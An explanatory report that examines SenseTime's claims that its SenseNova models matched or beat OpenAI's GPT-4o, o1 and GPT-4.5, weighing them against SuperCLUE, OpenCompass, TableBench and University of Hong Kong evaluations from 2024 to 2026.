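In July 2024, SuperCLUE ranked GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top two places. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came third, according to Jiang's *Alibaba’s AI model outperforms Chinese rivals, ranks just behind OpenAI, Anthropic* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Five Chinese developers finished ahead of GPT-4 Turbo: Alibaba, DeepSeek, SenseTime, the phone maker Oppo, and Zhipu AI with Tsinghua University.

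Jiang does not say which SenseTime model SuperCLUE tested. It was very probably SenseChat V5, because SuperCLUE presented the results as a review of the first half of the year and SenseTime launched 5.5 only in July. In that case, the ranking supports the April claim about GPT-4 Turbo, as SuperCLUE's May result did, but does not test the July claim. If SuperCLUE did test 5.5, the result suggests that the model did not match GPT-4o, at least on text questions in Chinese, since it ranked below both GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B.

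SenseTime's own reporting supports the same conclusion. For SenseNova 5.0, its interim results cite SuperCLUE and Auto Arena, a benchmark from Alibaba's DAMO Academy. The company says 5.0 ranked first in Chinese among Chinese models on Auto Arena and beat GPT-4 Turbo. The results came out seven weeks after the launch of 5.5 but cite no outside test of it, though SenseTime would have had good reason to include a favourable one.

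On 22 January 2025, Jiang, Li and Xu (2025) published an outside comparison of image understanding, *Evaluation Report on the Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*. (This Jiang is Zhenhui Jiang of the University of Hong Kong, not the reporter, and Haozhe Xu is not SenseTime's chief executive.) They tested 20 models in Chinese on perception, reasoning, aesthetic judgement and safety, and GPT-4o and Claude did best overall. The SenseTime model tested was SenseChat-Vision, which they accessed through its API.

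That result does not support parity with GPT-4o on images, but it is an imperfect test of Xu's claim. HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts* notes that SenseChat-Vision's score may have been lowered by its failure to respond to five or more prompts, because of sensitive content or for unknown reasons. Such failures matter to users but reveal little about how well a model understands images. The test also included aesthetic and safety questions, which differ from the three known benchmarks on Xu's list.

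By then SenseTime had much better outside results, but with a newer model. In January 2025 it launched the SenseNova Unified Large Model, which handles text and images in a single system. SenseTime reported that the model scored 68.3 in SuperCLUE's annual ranking, tying DeepSeek V3 for first place among Chinese models. This score is not comparable with SenseChat V5's higher one from May, because SuperCLUE changes its questions. The unified model scored 81.8 in the humanities part, the highest of any model, including OpenAI's o1. It scored 78.2 in calculation, the best in China.

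The company also announced the highest score in OpenCompass's multimodal evaluation, ahead of GPT-4o "by a substantial margin". This claim is stronger than "five of eight" because it refers to an overall score and a published ranking, though the ranking again comes from SenseTime's partner. SenseTime does not say which version of GPT-4o it beat, and OpenAI had updated the model more than once since May 2024. The result makes it credible that SenseTime had overtaken some version of GPT-4o on image benchmarks by January 2025, but it does not show that SenseNova 5.5 had done so six months earlier.

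## SenseNova V6 against GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, April 2025

SenseTime launched SenseNova V6 in Shanghai on 10 April 2025 (Xinmin, 2025). The two main models were V6, a general-purpose model that later rankings apparently list as V6 Pro, and V6 Reasoner. GPT-4o was eleven months old by then, and SenseTime added two newer OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4.5, to its comparisons.

| Speaker | SenseTime model | Rivals | Claim | Evidence named |
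|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, paraphrased | V6 | GPT-4o | ahead in fact-checking, numerical reasoning, data analysis and visualisation | TableBench |
| Xu, paraphrased | V6 Reasoner | o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | ahead in multimodal reasoning | none |
| company release | V6 | o1 | first in China in multimodal reasoning, "benchmarked against" o1 | none |
| company release | V6 | GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.0 Pro | language and multimodal reasoning "benchmarked against" both | a table of scores |
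| company release | V6 and V6 Reasoner | o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | "surpassed" both in multimodal and language reasoning | "independent evaluations" |

Xu's two claims come from Cao's South China Morning Post report, *Chinese AI firm SenseTime bets on multimodal models to stand out*. A Science and Technology Daily article carried by Huanqiu has a weaker version of the second claim. In that article, Xu uses the loose verb *duibiao* ("benchmark against") to compare V6's multimodal reasoning with o1, and claims a large lead only over GPT-4o, in data analysis. Both articles paraphrase him, so his exact words about o1 are uncertain.

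The comparison with GPT-4.5 can be traced only to SenseTime, and it is hardly a claim because the wording, "benchmarked against", is ambiguous. The release uses the clearer verbs "outperformed" and "surpassed" only for GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

Xu's direct quotations from the launch are about other subjects. A year after SenseTime quoted him on the scaling law, he told Cao that the strategy of making models ever larger had "hit a wall", because "we've nearly exhausted all text data that can be collected from the internet". He gave this as the reason to train on images, sound and video as well.

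### What TableBench tests

The four abilities in Xu's claim about GPT-4o are the four categories of TableBench, a set of 886 questions about tables. *TableBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a small table of an airline's fuel use and costs. The model might have to check whether higher fuel use went with higher spending, calculate how much operating expenses rose, estimate the next year's expenses, or write code that draws a line graph. The tables come from existing datasets, mostly financial reports and sports results, and the model receives them as text. The test therefore doesn't measure how well V6 understands images, which was SenseTime's main selling point.

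For most questions, software scores the answer by how closely its wording overlaps with a reference answer. For charts, it runs the model's code and checks the plotted values. Wu and colleagues tried three styles of reasoning. People scored 85.9, while GPT-4o scored 50.4 when it reasoned in words and 42.2 when it wrote out programming steps and predicted their results.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o on this test with all three methods, reaching 51.3 when reasoning in words. By April 2025, a score of about 50 was a modest target for a new model with more than 600 billion parameters, so it is easy to believe that V6 passed it.

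Developers can also train models specifically for TableBench. Wu and colleagues published about 20,000 training examples with the test, and training on them raised the score of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model from 16.8 to 35.3. There is no evidence that SenseTime used this data, but a high TableBench score can reflect practice with the format as well as general skill at analysing data.

Wu and colleagues did not test any SenseTime model. Cao does not give V6's score or say who ran the test or which version of GPT-4o V6 beat. OpenAI had released versions in May, August and November 2024. The November version scored up to nine points lower than the August one on five of the eight tests for which OpenCompass has scores for both.

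### The "independent evaluations" and the rankings of May 2025

SenseTime did not name the evaluator behind the "independent evaluations" in which its model surpassed o1, so readers cannot treat the phrase as evidence of outside testing. SuperCLUE and OpenCompass are obvious candidates, but the V6 rankings that SenseTime later advertised came out in May, after the launch. SenseTime may have meant that it ran tests designed by others, as it had with OpenCompass's code in April 2024.

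The May rankings were better evidence. On 28 May, SuperCLUE gave V6 Reasoner 62.96 points, which tied it with ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro for first place among Chinese models. V6 Reasoner also scored highest among Chinese models on agent tasks, in which a model completes a job in several steps. That month V6 Pro ranked first worldwide on OpenCompass's multimodal list with 80.4, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

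SenseTime announced these as "dual firsts" for "SenseNova V6", but two different models won them. In January, a single model had taken both titles.

SenseTime's announcement omits the foreign models' SuperCLUE scores, so it is unclear how V6 compares with o1 on that benchmark. At least one foreign model probably scored higher, because SenseTime claimed only "joint first in China" on SuperCLUE but a global first on OpenCompass. V6 did lead a strong and recent rival on OpenCompass, though that ranking comes from SenseTime's research partner.

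### The University of Hong Kong's tests

Researchers at the University of Hong Kong's business school, who had included SenseChat-Vision in an earlier image test, tested both V6 models in 2025. *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares 37 Chinese and American models released up to September of that year and lists the SenseTime models as SenseChat V6 Pro and SenseChat V6 (Thinking). The second is V6 Reasoner, which *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls "SenseNova V6 reasoning" in Chinese.

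The multimodal part covered the 32 models that accept images. Its questions required both the picture and the text, and came in four kinds:

- logic puzzles, which the researchers adapted from psychology and formal logic and rebuilt around pictures
- common sense, such as counting the real cats in a photograph
- school and university subjects, with questions from recent Chinese entrance examinations and from MMMU, a public benchmark
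- social situations, such as explaining the message of a cartoon, which the researchers wrote themselves

Twenty-nine master's and doctoral students marked the answers. They scored answers to questions with a definite answer as right or wrong, and rated open answers on a seven-point scale. Before each new question they practised on three answers that did not count, then marked all the models' answers in random order.

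The olympiad part used problems from the International and Chinese Mathematical Olympiads and similar competitions. All three graders had belonged to olympiad training teams in China or Hong Kong, and one had won a silver medal at the international competition. They marked correctness from 0 to 10 in half-point steps and rated logic and originality separately.

*Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a third test by the same group, this time of reasoning in text alone. The group wrote or heavily adapted 90% of the questions and took the rest from entrance examinations and public benchmarks. Thirty-eight postgraduates marked the answers of 36 models for accuracy, logic and conciseness.

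| Model | Multimodal reasoning | Olympiad mathematics | Text reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova V6 Reasoner | 80 | 27 | 80 |
| SenseNova V6 Pro | 75 | 8 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 12 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 11 | 86 |
| o3 | 87 | 38 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 44 | 89.5 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (thinking mode) | 85 | 20 | 93 |

V6 Pro was behind GPT-4o on all three of the group's tests. These results compare the two models more generally and don't address Xu's TableBench claim, which was about tables. The group did not test o1 or GPT-4.5, so the results cannot settle SenseTime's claims about either.

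On multimodal reasoning, GPT-4o came sixth, V6 Reasoner joint 11th and V6 Pro joint 22nd. The researchers' description of the test doesn't give the number of questions, which affects how much these gaps mean. If every answer were marked right or wrong, V6 Pro's nine-point deficit would exceed two standard errors with about 160 questions, but V6 Reasoner's four-point deficit would need about 740. V6 Pro was therefore probably weaker than GPT-4o on this material, while V6 Reasoner may have been about as good.

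In Olympiad mathematics, V6 Reasoner tied for ninth of 37, with more than twice GPT-4o's score. It also beat Doubao's thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that had become famous early that year. Most of its advantage over GPT-4o comes from being a reasoning model, though, since the non-reasoning V6 Pro scored only 8. V6 Reasoner trailed OpenAI's reasoning models o4-mini and o3, which scored 32 and 38.

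Both V6 models tied for 23rd of 36 on text reasoning, and GPT-4o was 16th. V6 Reasoner was only one or two points behind GPT-4o in basic logic, common sense and academic subjects. Its low rank came more from open questions, where it scored 68 to GPT-4o's 87 on decisions under uncertainty and 70 to 78 on ethics. These questions, such as how to distribute a scarce vaccine, have no single right answer, so the scores depend more on the graders' taste in writing.

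### Why the rankings disagree

V6 Pro ranked first on OpenCompass's multimodal list in May and joint 22nd in a Hong Kong test a few months later. Some of the fall is due to the Hong Kong test including models released after May, such as GPT-5, but that cannot explain why V6 Pro finished behind the older GPT-4o. The two rankings roughly agree about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which V6 Pro narrowly beat on OpenCompass and tied with in Hong Kong.

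One possible reason is that OpenCompass's questions are public. SenseTime describes the list as a selection of influential open-source academic test sets. Developers can tune their models to such sets, and the questions can end up in training data by accident. To keep models from answering from memory, the Hong Kong group wrote more than 300 original questions for its next image test (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, 2026, *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）*). But its 2025 test also drew on MMMU and old examination papers, so only part of it was new. Nobody has shown that V6 had memorised any answers.

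Language is a less likely explanation. The Hong Kong test was in Chinese, which should have helped a Chinese company's model, yet V6 Pro did worse there. V6 Reasoner was level with Doubao's thinking model on SuperCLUE, which also tests in Chinese, but 13 points behind it on the Hong Kong text test.

The scoring differs too. OpenCompass uses AI judges for some answers. For multiple choice it uses CircularEval, which repeats each question with the options in a different order and gives credit only if the model is right every time. The Hong Kong test used human graders, who also rated explanations of cartoons and moral dilemmas, which academic benchmarks mostly leave out. V6 Reasoner was weak on open questions in the text test, so this difference is the most likely reason for the gap, but it can't be checked because the published multimodal scores are overall totals.

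The Hong Kong ranking also has some odd results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked second in olympiad mathematics, came joint 22nd in multimodal reasoning, two points below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, beat o3. These results suggest that the test measures something narrower than multimodal reasoning, or that chance moved models by several places. The ranking is more independent of SenseTime than OpenCompass is, but its results should not automatically take precedence over OpenCompass's.

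### What outsiders could not check

SenseTime let people try V6 on its SenseChat website but did not publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights can run a fixed copy, repeat a test years later, and look for signs that the model has memorised a benchmark. Users of a website or paid service depend on the company to keep the same version available and cannot confirm the number of parameters. OpenAI also keeps the weights of GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 closed, but many more outsiders test its models.

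OpenCompass's academic leaderboard for text, as saved in December 2025, lists 58 models, including GPT-4.5 and two versions of GPT-4o. It has no SenseNova model, so it can't be used to compare V6 with GPT-4.5. The list includes 24 closed models, several of them Chinese, so closed weights don't explain SenseNova's absence.

Timing probably explains why V6 is missing. The newest models on the list date from 14 April 2025, four days after SenseTime's launch, so OpenCompass seems to have stopped adding models around then. But SenseNova 5.5 and the unified model of January 2025 are also missing, although the list includes many models from the same months. SenseTime's partner ranked the company's models on images but published no text scores for them there that could be used to test the claim about GPT-4.5.

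### V6.5 and the models of 2026

SenseTime launched V6.5 in July 2025 and shifted its main comparisons to models from Google and Anthropic. It described the model's reasoning as "on par with" Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in one part of the release and as "surpassing" them in another. It had similarly made both kinds of claim about GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. For live interaction, it still compared V6.5 with GPT-4o, which was by then 14 months old. For data analysis, it compared Raccoon, its office assistant, with Claude 4 Opus and o3, using tasks from its own clients. Xu's quote in the release describes AI as an "engine of productivity" and does not mention a rival.

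Results again differed between testers. V6.5 Pro came first on OpenCompass's multimodal list with 82.2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. On SuperCLUE's vision-language test of December 2025 it scored 75.35, and SenseTime (2026) claimed only first place in China. In the Hong Kong group's 2026 image test, Gemini 3 Pro came first. The researchers named five models in the top group, including Chinese ones from ByteDance and StepFun but none from SenseTime, and their written analysis does not say whether they tested any SenseTime model. They judged OpenAI's models about average among the leading international ones, so even beating OpenAI would no longer have meant leading this field.

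The August 2024 version of GPT-4o ranked fourth of 69 models at its release and has since dropped to 173rd of 248, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)*.

In July 2026 SenseTime presented a new flagship, SenseNova U1 Pro, which 羊城晚报's *AI moves beyond chatbots into real-world applications at WAIC* (2026) describes as a single model for understanding images, generating them and carrying out tasks. SenseNova 6.8 Flash followed on 2 November, focused on presentations, websites and 3D design. Neither TechNode's *SenseTime launches SenseNova 6.8 Flash for office and design workflows* (2026) nor 每日经济新闻's *商汤发布日日新SenseNova 6.8 Flash正式版，支持动态PPT及Agentic 3D设计* (2026) reports a comparison with a GPT model or an independent score. TechNode mentions only a demonstration by the Chinese technology site QbitAI. But a June 2026 headline in 每日经济新闻 still used *duibiao* to compare U1 Pro with GPT-Image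 2, OpenAI's image generator.

SenseTime has also begun to publish the weights of small models, including the eight-billion-parameter U1.5 Lite (TechNode, *SenseTime open-sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output*, 2026) and Loop-9B-Preview (TechNode, *SenseTime open-sources 9-billion-parameter AI model that reuses layers for deeper processing*, 2026). Outsiders can test these models far more thoroughly than they can test V6.

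The newest, U1.6, came out on 24 November 2026. It generates images and can find and correct its own errors, such as garbled lettering. 钛媒体's *商汤发布并开源SenseNova U1.6，Lite版已接入多款产品* reports only SenseTime's internal tests. In these, the Lite version scored about 10% higher than U1.5 Lite for aesthetics, and self-correction raised its score on dense infographics from 86.04 to 92.28. SenseTime did not compare U1.6 with an OpenAI model.
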